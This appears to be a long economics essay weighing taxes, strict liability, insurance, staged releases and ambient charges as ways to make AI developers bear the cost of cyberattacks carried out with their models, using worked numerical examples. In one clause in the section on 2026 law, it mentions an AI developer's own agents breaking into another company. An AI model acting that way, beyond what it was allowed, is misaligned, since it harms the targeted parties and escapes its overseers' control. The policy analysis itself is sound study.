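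In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose penalizing unsafe developers by taking back their tax benefits. Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft, describes a stronger version that also had surcharges for preventable risks, modeled on Pigouvian taxes. He notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge whether a model is safe. Taking back a credit is also a poor substitute for a corrective charge, because a developer that had received $20 million could lose at most that much, whether its model did $30 million of damage or $3 billion.

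### What if developers think the risk is small?

Even a government with a perfect tax base would face another problem, because developers may honestly believe their models are safer than everyone else thinks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies this problem using a model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI to everyone or test it on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, the developer releases the AI fully or withdraws it.

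If a developer pays a charge only after harm occurs, its decision to release depends on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose a release would earn the developer $100 million but might lead to a disaster that costs other people $1 billion. The government puts the probability of disaster at 15 percent, so it expects $150 million of harm. The developer puts it at 5 percent. It knows it would have to pay for the whole disaster, but it expects to pay only $50 million, so it goes ahead. If it shared the government's estimate, the charge would deter the release.

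With a charge in advance, the developer would owe $150 million whatever it believes about the risk, so it doesn't release the model. But the charge may still be too low if the developer would itself suffer from the harm, for example because attackers might use the model against its own systems. An optimistic developer underestimates that danger too, so the government would have to raise the charge to make up for it.

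The larger problem comes at the testing stage. Suppose that testing the model on many users would do $40 million of expected harm, and that a full release would be worth $80 million if the test went well. The government thinks the test has a 25 percent chance of going well, so it values the information at $20 million and concludes that the test isn't worth running. The developer thinks the chance is 75 percent and values the information at $60 million, so it pays the $40 million charge and runs the test.

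To stop it, the government would have to add the $40 million difference between the two valuations to the charge. It can work out that difference only if it knows what the developer believes. If it asks, the developer will claim to be just as worried as the government, because more worried developers pay less. The best the government can do with a single rate is to set it for the average developer, so some will still test on too many people and others on too few.

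Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a regulator that limits the number of users in the test, then approves the release or orders a withdrawal based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe. In their model, every developer wants to test at least as widely as the regulator would allow, so they all test up to the limit.

This is a good argument for staged releases but a weaker one against charges, because it concerns only a charge that rises in proportion to the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax that took all of a developer's revenue whenever it chose the wrong number of users would work as well as approval, though such a tax would in effect be an approval rule. They also cite later work by Joshua Gans in which an advance tax does reach the best outcome, in a setting without private disagreement about the risk.

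Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, requiring approval blocks a useful product. They accept that charges after harm work well where developers know much more than regulators, the two disagree little, and courts can enforce payment.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of a limited release that generates information about risk. But its users were vetted defenders, so the release could show how many flaws the model finds and much less about what criminals would do with it. A developer also can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. For downloadable models, Guerreiro and colleagues' policy therefore reduces to allowing or forbidding the release based on the best estimate available at the time.

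The 2026 version weakens one part of the case against advance charges. In the earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assumed that the developer suffers from the harm as much as any household does. The 2026 version lets the developer's exposure to the harm vary. If that exposure is zero, a plain advance charge leads to the right decision about full release. The testing problem remains, and both versions recommend the same policy.

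### How should a government set an uncertain rate?

A limit on the number of users is a form of quantity regulation. Economists have debated whether charges or quantity limits work better ever since Martin Weitzman compared the two in 1974, for cases where the government doesn't know how much it costs a company to reduce harm.

Suppose a developer is deciding how many unvetted customers may use its model's hacking features. If n thousand customers already have access, then, in millions of dollars,

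expected harm from the next thousand = 2n

profit from the next thousand = 30 − n if demand is high, or 18 − n if demand is low

The best number of customers is the one at which an additional customer would add as much harm as profit. That is 10,000 customers if demand is high and 6,000 if it is low. The developer knows which case it faces, but the government considers the two equally likely. The government could charge $16 million per thousand customers or limit the developer to 8,000 customers. Either would be right for average demand.

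| Policy | Customers if demand is high | Customers if demand is low | Loss to society in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 10,000 | 6,000 | none |
| Flat charge of $16 million per thousand | 14,000 | 2,000 | $24 million |
| Limit of 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | $6 million |
| Charge that rises with the harm | 10,000 | 6,000 | none |

The limit works better than the flat charge here because, as the number of customers grows, the harm from each additional customer rises quickly while the profit from each falls slowly. A small mistake in the rate therefore leads to a large mistake in access. Weitzman showed that the flat charge works better in the opposite case. For instance, if every additional thousand customers did the same harm, the flat charge would be right whatever the demand.

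Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, objected that a government doesn't have to use a flat rate. It can publish a schedule that sets the total bill equal to the total harm. In the example, the bill would be $1 million for 1,000 customers, $4 million for 2,000 and $100 million for 10,000. The developer then chooses the best number of customers itself. The government doesn't need to know the developer's profits, but it would need a good estimate of them to set either a flat rate or a limit.

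Kaplow and Shavell proved that this advantage also holds when the harm is uncertain, in which case the tax schedule should equal expected harm. Some decisions will look wrong in hindsight, but no other rule would do better with the same information. A limit is equivalent to a tax of zero up to the limit and an infinite tax beyond it, which rarely resembles the harm.

This is the best theoretical argument for an expected-harm charge, but it assumes that the government can observe the harmful activity. AI misuse has no unit comparable to tons of emissions. The proof also assumes that the size of the harm is independent of the cost of reducing it. That is reasonable for a pollutant, whose effect on people's lungs doesn't depend on the price of a filter. With AI, the same capability can make a model both more dangerous and more profitable to sell widely. Kaplow and Shavell say that the schedule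 would then need some adjustment but would still work better than a limit.

When there are several developers, the right rate for each also depends on what the others release. Kaplow and Shavell expect companies and governments to learn the right rate over a few rounds, as they might with weekly sulfur dioxide emissions. But AI models change so quickly that the rate may never settle.

A government that did choose a flat rate would probably set it equal to expected marginal damage. Chavez and Stranlund (2008), in *A Note on Emissions Taxes and Incomplete Information*, showed that this is generally inefficient if marginal damage rises and the government doesn't know how strongly companies will react. In the example, suppose that raising the rate by $1 million might make the developer drop either 500 customers or 1,500. If the developer is the kind that reacts more strongly, it also has more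 customers at any given rate, so each extra customer adds more harm. A higher rate therefore reduces customer numbers most when each extra customer adds the most harm.

Under Chavez and Stranlund's formula, the best flat rate in this example rises from $16 million to about $17.1 million per thousand, even though expected marginal damage at that rate is only about $13.7 million. They also found that rates should differ between companies if the government can tell which ones are likely to react more strongly to the charge, and it might well be able to, since there are only a handful of large AI developers. The size of these corrections depends on how steeply harm rises, which nobody has measured for AI, and errors in estimating the harm itself are likely to be far larger.

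### How much should helping defenders reduce the bill?

The harm estimate also has to account for the attacks a model prevents. Suppose a model adds $300 million a year to expected attack losses but prevents $200 million by helping defenders find and fix flaws. It seems fair to charge the developer the $100 million difference.

But suppose $150 million of the averted losses would have fallen on companies that buy the model, and that they pay the developer $150 million for this protection. The other $50 million is spillover protection for people who pay nothing. If the government also subtracts the $150 million from the charge, it rewards the developer twice for the same benefit. It should subtract only the $50 million, which makes the charge $250 million.

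The difference can decide whether the developer releases the model. Suppose the model costs $120 million a year to build and run, and other customers pay $100 million for uses unrelated to security, the full value of those uses to them. Society then gets $300 million of benefits for $420 million of costs and harm, a loss of $120 million. With the $100 million charge, the developer earns $250 million, pays $220 million and releases the model. With the $250 million charge, the developer would lose $120 million, the same as society, so it doesn't release the model.

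The test for defender subsidies used b for what a defense saves its owner and s for what it saves others. Here the government should subtract only s. If the model's customers protect themselves in a way that sends attackers elsewhere, s is negative and the charge should be more than $300 million.

Customers may also pay less than their protection is worth. If they paid only $90 million, the developer's revenue would understate the model's value by $60 million, and the right deduction for a yes-or-no decision about release would be $110 million. This deduction would be hard to apply, because the government would have to guess how much customers would have been willing to pay. It would also have to explain why other companies get no refund when their customers pay less than a product is worth to them.

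The case for a deduction is clearer when a developer gives defenders free access, as Anthropic has done for some maintainers of open-source software. Nobody has paid for the benefit, so the deduction should include all of it, which also gives developers a reason to donate more. But a deduction for each flaw found would be far too large, because thousands of Glasswing's findings are still unpatched.

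### What does each lever require a regulator to know?

A defender subsidy also needs estimates, but officials can check whether a clinic has installed a patch, and the benefit to others is sometimes fairly obvious, as with repairs to widely shared code. An expected-harm charge is rarely that easy to set, because it requires a forecast of crimes. A charge after the harm would be based on actual losses instead, but somebody would have to trace those losses to a developer.

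| Lever | What the regulator must measure | What it must estimate | What it doesn't need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or compute tax | Tokens sold or computing power used | Average harm per unit | How good the safeguards are, which is why the tax doesn't improve them |
| Flat charge on expected harm | Hacking ability, safeguards and access | Marginal harm, and how developers will react | Who will carry out the attacks |
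| Schedule equal to expected harm | Hacking ability, safeguards and access | Harm at every level of access, minus defensive benefits nobody pays for | Developers' costs and profits |
| Staged testing and approval | Number of test users, and the results | Harm and benefit of the test and of a full release | Developers' private beliefs |
| Tax credit for safety research | Spending on qualifying research | How much of it is really new and really about safety | The size of cyber losses, unless the credit is meant to match them |
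| Defender subsidy | Defenses that organizations have installed | Benefit to the owner and to others, and what the owner would have bought anyway | Which AI model attackers use |

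## What changes when harm is a matter of chance?

A factory with steady emissions can expect roughly the same tax bill every year, but an AI developer may go decades without contributing to a major cyberattack, then contribute to one that costs $10 billion. A government could charge the developer in advance for the expected harm, make it pay after an attack, or reward it for every year without one. All three can give the developer the same incentive to be careful, but the sums involved are very different.

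### What does it cost to encourage one precaution?

Suppose a developer's model creates a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that costs other people $10 billion. The developer could halve that chance by spending $60 million a year to monitor its users more closely. Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $100 million a year, so society would gain $40 million a year after the cost of monitoring.

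Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. It owes nothing in most years and $10 billion after an attack. The precaution saves it an average of $100 million a year (1 percent of $10 billion), so it spends the $60 million. The government has to measure the loss and establish who caused it, which may be hard with AI, but it doesn't need to know what the precaution costs or even that it exists.

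The government could instead pay a bonus for each year without an attack. The bonus would have to be $10 billion to create the same incentive, because the precaution raises the developer's chance of receiving it by only one percentage point. The developer would collect it in 99 years out of 100. If the government knew what the precaution cost, it could offer slightly more than $6 billion, the smallest bonus that would make the precaution worthwhile. It would still spend almost $6 billion a year on average to prevent $100 million of expected harm.

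Paying for the precaution itself costs just $60 million, but it works only if officials can check that the precaution is being taken. They can confirm that a developer has bought monitoring software, but they will find it much harder to know whether anyone acts on the alerts.

### Why might a tax backfire on a risk-averse company?

Liability and the bonus both make a year without an attack $10 billion better for the developer than a year with one. A risk-neutral company, which cares only about its average profit, responds to both the same way. A risk-averse company would give up some average profit to avoid a large loss, and it may respond differently.

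Just and Zilberman (1979), in *Asymmetry of Taxes and Subsidies in Regulating Stochastic Mishap*, compared how taxes and subsidies work when harm is a matter of chance. Finkelshtain and Kislev (2004), in *Taxes and subsidies in a polluting and politically powerful industry*, summarize their finding that subsidies reduce the risk of pollution, but that a tax is certain to do so only under extra assumptions about companies' attitudes to risk. The effects differ mainly because the two policies leave companies with different incomes.

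To see why income matters, note that a company pays for a precaution even if the accident happens anyway. The precaution makes a disaster less likely but leaves the company slightly poorer if one occurs. The company buys it if

reduction in the chance of an accident × benefit of avoiding one > average sacrifice from spending the money

A higher tax increases both sides. The company gains more by avoiding an accident, but an accident would also leave it poorer, so it would miss the $60 million more. A higher bonus increases the left side and reduces the right, because a company that has just received a larger bonus would miss the $60 million less. A higher bonus therefore always encourages the precaution, while a higher tax could discourage it.

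For example, suppose the developer has $10.1 billion and scores the hardship of each outcome as 1,000,000 ÷ W, where W is its remaining wealth in millions of dollars. Under liability, an attack leaves it with $100 million if it skipped the precaution, a score of 10,000, and $40 million if it bought the precaution, a score of 25,000. The precaution halves the chance of an attack but makes an attack two and a half times as bad for the developer.

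| Policy | Average hardship without the precaution | Average hardship with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $10 billion after an attack | 297 | 349 |
| Receive $10 billion for a year without one | 50.7 | 50.4 |

This developer skips the precaution under liability and buys it under the bonus. The example is deliberately extreme, and a less risk-averse developer would buy the precaution under both policies, as would one with plenty of money left after paying. Large companies whose shareholders own many other investments should also be fairly close to risk-neutral. The backfire is mainly a concern for companies that one accident could nearly ruin.

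Risk aversion also affects who should bear the risk. Graff Zivin, Just and Zilberman (2003), in *Risk Aversion, Liability Rules, and Safety*, studied a polluter and a victim who can negotiate. If only the victim is risk-averse, the polluter should be fully liable. If only the polluter is risk-averse, no level of liability is optimal, and the best contract pays the polluter for its precautions whether or not an accident follows. A large AI developer and a small clinic look more like the first case, which favors liability. A start-up whose model might be used against a large bank looks more like the second.

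Legal economists disagree about how risk aversion should affect the legal standard of care. Shavell (2024) argues for a standard below the conventionally efficient level, because relaxing it slightly costs society almost nothing and reduces the risk borne by the people subject to it. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, concludes that risk aversion and expensive insurance justify a higher standard. Stricter care also reduces the risk to victims, so the right standard depends partly on whose risk matters more.

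### Which policies work when officials see only the damage?

Sproul and Zilberman (2011), in *Accidents Happen*, assumed risk-neutral companies and asked what a government can do if it can see the damage and who caused it, but not what precautions anyone took. In their model, a company first decides how much to spend on prevention. If an accident happens, the company then decides how much to spend on limiting the damage.

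With no regulation, the company still takes some care, because accidents also hurt the company itself. If an attack would cost our developer $2 billion, the precaution would save it $20 million a year, which isn't enough to justify spending $60 million. Once the accident has happened, the company has no financial reason to help anyone else. Sproul and Zilberman's example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant had switched off safety equipment to save money, and during the disaster it denied the leak and gave doctors no information about the chemical.

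They found three policies that lead to the best outcome.

*Strict liability* makes the developer pay for all the harm it does to others. It encourages both prevention and a good response to attacks, whereas a charge paid in advance encourages only prevention. Suppose the developer could spend $50 million during an attack on shutting down the attackers' accounts and warning their targets, which would reduce losses by $500 million. Under strict liability, it would save $450 million overall. If it had already paid a fixed charge for the year, it would save nothing, unless a good response lowered its future charges.

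*A subsidy tied to outcomes* pays the developer the difference between a fixed threshold and the harm it causes. With a threshold of $10 billion, this is the no-accident bonus. The government has to pay in years without an attack because it would otherwise reward attacks. If the threshold were $12 billion and the government paid only after an attack, an attack that did $10 billion of harm would earn the developer $2 billion. A precaution that halved the chance of an attack would then cost the developer $20 million a year in lost subsidies, so it would refuse the precaution even if the precaution itself were free. If the government also paid the full $12 billion in years without an attack, avoiding one would again be worth $10 billion to the developer.

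The threshold must also stay the same however bad the accident is. If the government paid a company for the damage it prevented after an accident, a worse accident would let the company prevent more damage and collect a larger payment. The refrigerant factories exploited the same kind of mistake when they produced extra waste gas to be paid for destroying it.

The government needs to offer a $10 billion bonus only if it can never make the developer pay anything. Otherwise, it could offer the developer a fixed yearly sum for accepting strict liability. The developer would need $100 million to cover its average liability and $60 million for the precaution, so it would agree for slightly more than $160 million. The government would get back an average of $100 million in liability payments, leaving a net cost of about $60 million.

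Even the smaller subsidy becomes expensive when the government can't tell safe companies from risky ones, because it must pay every company enough to persuade the most reluctant one. If nine developers would each accept $160 million a year and the tenth needed $1 billion, the government would pay $10 billion a year instead of $2.44 billion.

*Compulsory mutual insurance* keeps the money within the industry. Each company pays into a common pool for all the harm it causes, and the pool pays every company the industry's average expected harm each year. If one developer has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss and another has a 3 percent chance, each receives $200 million a year. The safer one pays in an average of $100 million a year and so gains, while the riskier one pays in an average of $300 million and would leave if membership were voluntary.

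The company responsible for an accident still pays the full cost, so this policy doesn't spread that cost, despite its name. It doesn't compensate victims either. The pool balances only on average. In this example, it would typically pay out $400 million a year for 25 years before receiving $10 billion, so it would need to borrow heavily.

The entry problem from the factory example remains when harm is random. Sproul and Zilberman point out that the subsidy and the pool attract companies whose activities do more harm than good. If the government can't identify and exclude them, only strict liability produces the right mix of companies.

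### What if the developer can't pay?

Strict liability would fail in the example if the developer had only $3 billion. An attack would bankrupt it, but it couldn't lose more than that, whatever a court awarded. The precaution would save it an average of $30 million a year (1 percent of $3 billion), so it wouldn't spend the $60 million. The developer would need more than $6 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth buying.

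A company in this position is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages it might owe. Steven Shavell analyzed the problem in 1986. Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If our developer doesn't take the precaution, insurance for the full $10 billion would cost it at least $200 million a year, while going uninsured would cost it an average of $60 million a year.

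The largest AI developers could probably survive a $10 billion judgment but might not survive one for $500 billion. Start-ups that release open-weight models could go bankrupt over much less. A rich company might also put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, if the courts allow it.

An expected-harm tax avoids part of this problem because a company can often afford the tax even if it could never pay for the actual harm (Shavell 2010, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*). The $3 billion developer can pay $200 million a year. But the tax encourages the developer to take the precaution only if doing so lowers its tax bill. Shavell assumes that the tax can't reflect precautions, because they are costly to verify or because companies choose them later. Under that assumption, companies take no precautions, though the tax still discourages them from doing too much of the dangerous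 activity.

The government could also require developers to buy insurance. The insurer would have reason to inspect the precautions, since it loses money if it underestimates the risk. But Franzoni's 2025 paper reports that insurers often add 30 to 40 percent to expected claims to cover their own costs and profits. With 35 percent added, our developer's premium would be $270 million without the precaution and $135 million with it.

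Another option is to make developers share the cost of large accidents. Suppose there are ten identical developers. Whichever one causes an attack pays the first $1 billion, and all ten split the remaining $9 billion equally. Each developer can then afford its share, and the victims receive the full $10 billion. But the developer responsible pays only $1.9 billion, so the precaution saves it $19 million a year.

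| Policy for the $3 billion developer | Average yearly bill without the precaution | Average yearly bill with it | Does it spend the $60 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $60 million | $30 million | No |
| Advance charge that ignores the precaution | $200 million | $200 million | No |
| Advance charge that reflects the precaution | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance with inspections | $270 million | $135 million | Yes |
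| Liability shared among ten developers | $200 million | $181 million | No |

The other nine developers receive the remaining $81 million of the benefit in the last row, saving $9 million each. Together they would gain from making the tenth developer take the precaution, so an industry that shares liability has a reason to police its members. That might work among ten developers who can inspect each other, but competitors guard their secrets, and antitrust law could limit their cooperation.

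Liability and an advance charge can also work together. Shavell found that companies that might escape a lawsuit should pay in full when they are sued, and be taxed only for the harm that liability misses. The same reasoning suggests making our developer liable for the $3 billion it can pay and charging it in advance for the other $7 billion. The precaution would then save the developer $30 million in liability, plus $70 million in charges if officials can observe it. The two savings together are enough to justify the precaution.

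Shavell suspects that taxes work better for air pollution, where each ton does similar harm and victims can rarely prove who emitted it. He expects liability to work better for oil spills and crane accidents, where the danger varies from company to company and depends on precautions that are hard to observe. AI cyber risk fits neither case neatly, because developers' precautions also vary and are hard to observe, but the harm can be as hard to trace as air pollution.

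### What does nuclear power show about shared liability?

The United States has used shared liability for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. When the economist Anthony Heyes described the system in the policy magazine Regulation in 2002, each reactor's operator had to carry $200 million of insurance. If an accident did more damage than that, all operators shared the excess equally, up to about $88 million for each of the country's 103 reactors. This limited the industry's total liability to about $9.5 billion, while credible estimates of the damage from a serious accident ran into the hundreds of billions.

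A cap on liability weakens the incentive to take precautions, just as a lack of assets does. If the law limited a rich developer's liability to $3 billion, the precaution would save it only $30 million a year, the same as for the developer with $3 billion of assets. Heyes accepts that a nuclear operator would still lose its plant and its reputation in an accident, but thinks the cap leaves much more of the work of preventing accidents to government inspectors.

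Some defenders of the law argued that it wasn't a subsidy because no accident had exceeded the limit. Heyes replied that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be subsidizing him whether or not he crashed. He is right, but nobody knows how large the nuclear subsidy is. One study estimated it at up to $33 million per reactor per year. Heyes and a co-author then corrected an error in that study, which cut the estimate to about a tenth.

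Heyes didn't trust his own figure either, and admitted, "I know squat about nuclear power." Both estimates were inferred from insurance premiums, which assumes that insurers know the true risk of a catastrophe. He thought nobody did, and that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The law began as a ten-year measure to help a new industry, but both houses of Congress voted to renew it again in 2002. An AI industry that developed under a liability cap would probably fight just as hard to keep it.

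There can still be good reasons for a cap. Jin and Kite-Powell (1999) modeled foreign tanker companies that respond to higher liability by committing fewer ships to the American oil trade. A higher limit makes the companies bear more of the cost of spills, but Americans lose some of the benefits of imported oil. The best limit balances these two effects. An AI developer might similarly withhold a useful model from a country with unlimited liability. That would be a loss if the model did more good than harm, but otherwise it is what liability is supposed to achieve.

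Shared liability would also be harder to arrange for AI. In 2002, the nuclear industry could spread the cost of an accident over 103 reactors, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Five developers would each have to be liable for about $1.8 billion to match the maximum that reactor operators together could have owed to the shared layer after one accident. The nuclear industry also has a regulator that inspects every plant, which partly makes up for the weak incentives.

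### Can anyone price a loss that has never happened?

A government setting a charge and an insurer setting a premium both need to know whether the annual chance of a disastrous attack is 1 percent or 2 percent, but they can learn very little from experience. The probability of going 20 years without an attack is 82 percent if the annual chance is 1 percent, and 67 percent if it is 2 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would be only 55 percent confident in the lower figure after 20 years without an attack, and by then the models in question would be long obsolete.

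Strict liability spares the government this estimate, but the developer still has to make one when it decides which precautions to buy. The developer probably knows its own model better than anyone else does, though it may be too optimistic. Compulsory insurance adds an insurer, which has money at stake and no attachment to the model. But as Heyes's example suggests, the insurer can be as ignorant as everyone else. A cautious insurer will then charge far more than the expected loss or refuse to sell the policy.

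Losses that arrive together make insurance even harder. An insurer with 100 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $100 million, can expect average claims of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, more than five customers will claim in fewer than one year in 1,000, so a $500 million reserve is nearly always enough. But if one flaw in shared software would hit all 100 customers at once, the insurer faces, on average, no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of claims in the remaining year.

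Expected claims are the same whether losses are independent or correlated, but with correlated losses the insurer needs $10 billion in reserve. If investors want 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve adds $500 million a year to premiums, compared with $25 million when losses are independent. This is why October's flaws in PHP worried insurers. A widely used AI model could create the same problem, because one method of getting around its safeguards might help many attackers at once.

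Sproul and Zilberman left this problem for later research. Their model assumes risk-neutral companies, which care only about averages, so it leaves out how much correlation matters to whoever has to find $10 billion in one year. An expected-harm charge of $100 million a year would take a century to raise enough for one attack, so the government would have to be ready to borrow the rest if an attack came sooner.

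Private insurance is therefore unlikely to cover very large losses in full. A government could require developers to insure up to the amount insurers will cover, then charge them in advance for the risk above it. The charge would still be based on a guess, but the alternative is to charge nothing for the worst outcomes, as Price-Anderson does above its cap.

### What does the law require of AI developers in 2026?

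In the United States, AI developers face no general system of strict liability. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the main source of law as tort, the part of the common law that lets injured people sue those who harmed them. Rules that apply before harm occurs remain weak. Courts have begun to hear the first large group of tort cases about general-purpose AI models, including several against OpenAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies. State and federal lawmakers have also started to change the liability rules, but mostly in response to harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly caused, not cyberattacks.

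Ramakrishnan thinks courts should rely mainly on negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. He argues that this rule better accounts for the benefits AI provides to people who don't pay for them. Other legal scholars, including Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson, have argued for strict liability, at least for the most dangerous AI.

A negligence rule can work better than strict liability for developers with limited assets. If a court would consider the $60 million precaution reasonable, a developer that takes it owes nothing after an attack. The precaution therefore removes the developer's entire 2 percent risk of having to pay, whereas under strict liability it removes only half. A developer with slightly more than $3 billion in assets would take the precaution under negligence, compared with more than $6 billion under strict liability.

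But this works only if the court knows about the precaution and can tell whether the developer took it. A careful developer also pays nothing for the $100 million of expected harm that remains each year. So some developers would release models that do more harm than good, as with the factories that could pollute freely up to a legal limit.

Victims of cyberattacks may also find it hard to win in court, because their losses are mostly financial and developers' duty of care may not cover them. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend that duty to more economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. He also wants juries to be able to hear cases without further proof of carelessness when a model's behavior resembles a crime. Both changes would help victims much more when a developer's own AI agents break into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face,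 than when a criminal uses the model.

Liability could make AI less safe in one respect. A developer that investigates a danger and records its findings may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Ramakrishnan fears that developers will therefore study and disclose fewer risks, even though society relies on them to discover most risks. He concludes that the government or independent experts must check developers' work before harm occurs. An expected-harm charge could create the same problem, since a developer that discovered a new danger in its model would owe more. The government could reduce this problem by doing the tests itself or by fining developers that hide results.

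Insurers so far have little evidence for pricing AI developers' liability. Cyber insurance claims record what happened to the companies that were attacked, but seldom which AI model the attackers used. Insurers would also have to guess how courts will divide the blame between the developer, the software vendor and the victim. The first cases are still under way, so there are almost no judgments on which to base a premium.

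## What if nobody can tell whose AI did the harm?

Farmers spread fertilizer on their fields, and rain washes some of it into a lake, where it feeds algae that kill the fish. A monitoring station can measure how much fertilizer is in the lake but not how much came from each farm. Economists call this nonpoint pollution. Similarly, a hospital can add up what an AI-enabled attack cost it without learning whose model the attackers used. Strict liability doesn't help in such a case, because the court can't tell which developer to hold liable.

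*Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985) proposed an ambient charge, which makes every suspected polluter pay for the whole group's pollution. Segerson published the journal version in 1988. The idea builds on Bengt Holmström's work on teams, where an employer sees what the team produced but not who worked hard.

### How can a charge work without a culprit?

Suppose five farms drain into a lake, and each kilogram of fertilizer that reaches it does $10 of harm. One farmer could keep a kilogram out for $6, which would leave society $4 better off. If the government charged the five farms equal shares of the harm, he would save only $2, so he wouldn't do it. Under an ambient charge, each farmer pays $10 for every kilogram in the lake, whoever put it there, so he saves $10 by spending $6. His neighbors also save $10 each, but that doesn't weaken his incentive.

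The same reasoning works for five AI developers. Let x be the harm that a developer's model does in a year, in dollars, and let R(x) be the developer's profit before any charge. Profit rises with x up to a point, because safeguards cost money and turn away some customers. The government sees only the total, and bills every developer for all of it. The first developer therefore keeps

R(x₁) − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)

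It will accept another dollar of harm only if that brings in more than a dollar of profit, which is the rule a corrective charge is meant to produce. The other four terms raise its bill, but it can't change them. Segerson (2022) explains in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* that when individual contributions add up, following this rule is each polluter's best choice whatever the others do.

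An ambient charge on actual losses also doesn't require the government to forecast crimes, as an expected-harm charge would, but it does require a reliable total of those losses.

### Who gets the extra money?

If the five developers' models together do $1 billion of harm, each developer owes $1 billion and the government collects $5 billion. Segerson accepted this imbalance because if the payments had to add up to the harm, each developer would save only part of what its precautions were worth, which would weaken its incentive to take them.

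The government can return the excess as long as the refund doesn't depend on the harm that actually occurs. If it expects $1 billion of harm, it can promise each developer a fixed refund of $800 million. Each then pays $200 million in a typical year, and their payments add up to the harm.

| Measured harm in the year | Each developer pays | Government collects |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | −$300 million | −$1.5 billion |
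| $1 billion | $200 million | $1 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $700 million | $3.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $9.2 billion | $46 billion |

Payments between the government and the developers net to zero only in a year when damage matches expectations. In a quiet year the government pays the developers, and after a disaster it bills them, in total, for several times the damage. That makes the judgment-proof problem much worse, because after a $10 billion attack each of the five developers would need more than $9 billion to pay its bill in full.

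Segerson's general formula also includes a fine:

payment = t × (measured pollution − target), plus a fixed fine k if pollution exceeds the target

A rebate of $800 million is the same as a target of $800 million with t equal to 1. The government can use the rate t alone, the fine alone or both. With the fine alone, the government never has to pay anyone, but developers may not cut harm even when they would all gain by doing so. Suppose harm is $1.5 billion, the target is $1 billion, and each of the five developers could cut $100 million of harm for $50 million. If all five do so, they meet the target and each avoids a fine of $300 million. But if one developer expects another to fail, it does nothing either, because its own $50 million would be wasted. Under the proportional charge with t equal to 1, cutting its harm reduces a developer's charge by $100 million whatever the others do.

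Another way to collect less is to bill one developer chosen by lottery. Segerson notes in a review that this can balance the budget and still give the right incentives, but only if the polluters are sufficiently risk-averse. Governments might also struggle to explain why a randomly chosen company owes $1 billion.

### What if developers doubt that they make a difference?

The charge works only if each polluter believes that its own conduct changes the total. In *The regulation of non-point-source pollution under imperfect and asymmetric information* (1992), Cabe and Herriges examined what happens when farmers and regulators disagree about where pollution goes. A farmer who thinks his fertilizer never reaches the lake sees the charge as a fixed cost of farming. The regulator may therefore have to find out what farmers believe and perhaps change their minds. Cabe and Herriges also warned in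 an earlier version, *The Regulation of Heterogenous Non-Point Sources of Pollution Under Imperfect Information* (1990), that measuring the pollution could cost more than the charge is worth.

When there are thousands of polluters, each may reasonably assume that it can't change total pollution. Tsur and de Gorter (2012) designed a different mechanism for that case in *Dynamic regulation of nonpoint source pollution*. A handful of AI developers shouldn't have this problem, but they have another reason to doubt that their own actions change total harm, because attackers can switch models.

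Two developers might have models that are equally good at hacking and equally easy to misuse, and that together do $1 billion of harm. If both improved their safeguards, at a cost of $100 million each, harm would fall to $400 million. But if only one improved, attackers would all use the other model and do as much harm as before. Under the ambient charge, a developer that acts alone spends $100 million without lowering its charge, so both may keep their current safeguards. If both have already improved, neither wants to return to its old safeguards, because its charge would rise by $600 million.

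If investigators could trace every attack, this trap would disappear. Each developer would initially owe $500 million for its half of the attacks. A developer that improved its safeguards would push the attackers onto its rival and owe nothing, which would give the rival an even stronger reason to improve. The ambient charge substitutes well for tracing when each developer's contribution adds to the total harm, but much less well when attackers look for the weakest safeguards.

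### Could the developers gang up, or refuse to pay?

Each dollar of harm costs the five developers $5 between them, so as a group they would gain by spending up to $5 to prevent it. Suppose a feature earns them $300 million in total and does $100 million of harm. Society is better off with the feature, but the developers would save $500 million in charges by agreeing to withdraw it.

The government could prevent this by dividing the rate by five, so that the group's total bill equals the harm. But if the developers don't cooperate, each has only a fifth of the right incentive. The government therefore has to know how closely they work together. Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution and Cooperation*, treat this as an objection to ambient charges, separate from the practical difficulties that earlier economists raised.

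The government could instead charge only for harm above the efficient level. If everyone behaves as planned, nobody pays and nobody gains by colluding. Athanassoglou (2009), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Pollution Control Policy*, designed a more elaborate scheme with the same property, but found that the property generally fails when pollution is partly random. In his example, polluters then pay on average, and pay more when pollution fluctuates more. This is a concern for cyber risk because cyber losses fluctuate a great deal.

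Unfairness may be harder to fix than collusion. A developer that eliminated all misuse of its model would still pay the same charge as its most careless competitor. *On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism* warns that the public may seriously resist ambient charges even though they perform well in experiments. A government could give careful developers bigger rebates, but to identify them it would need some of the information it lacked, and it chose an ambient charge because it lacked that information.

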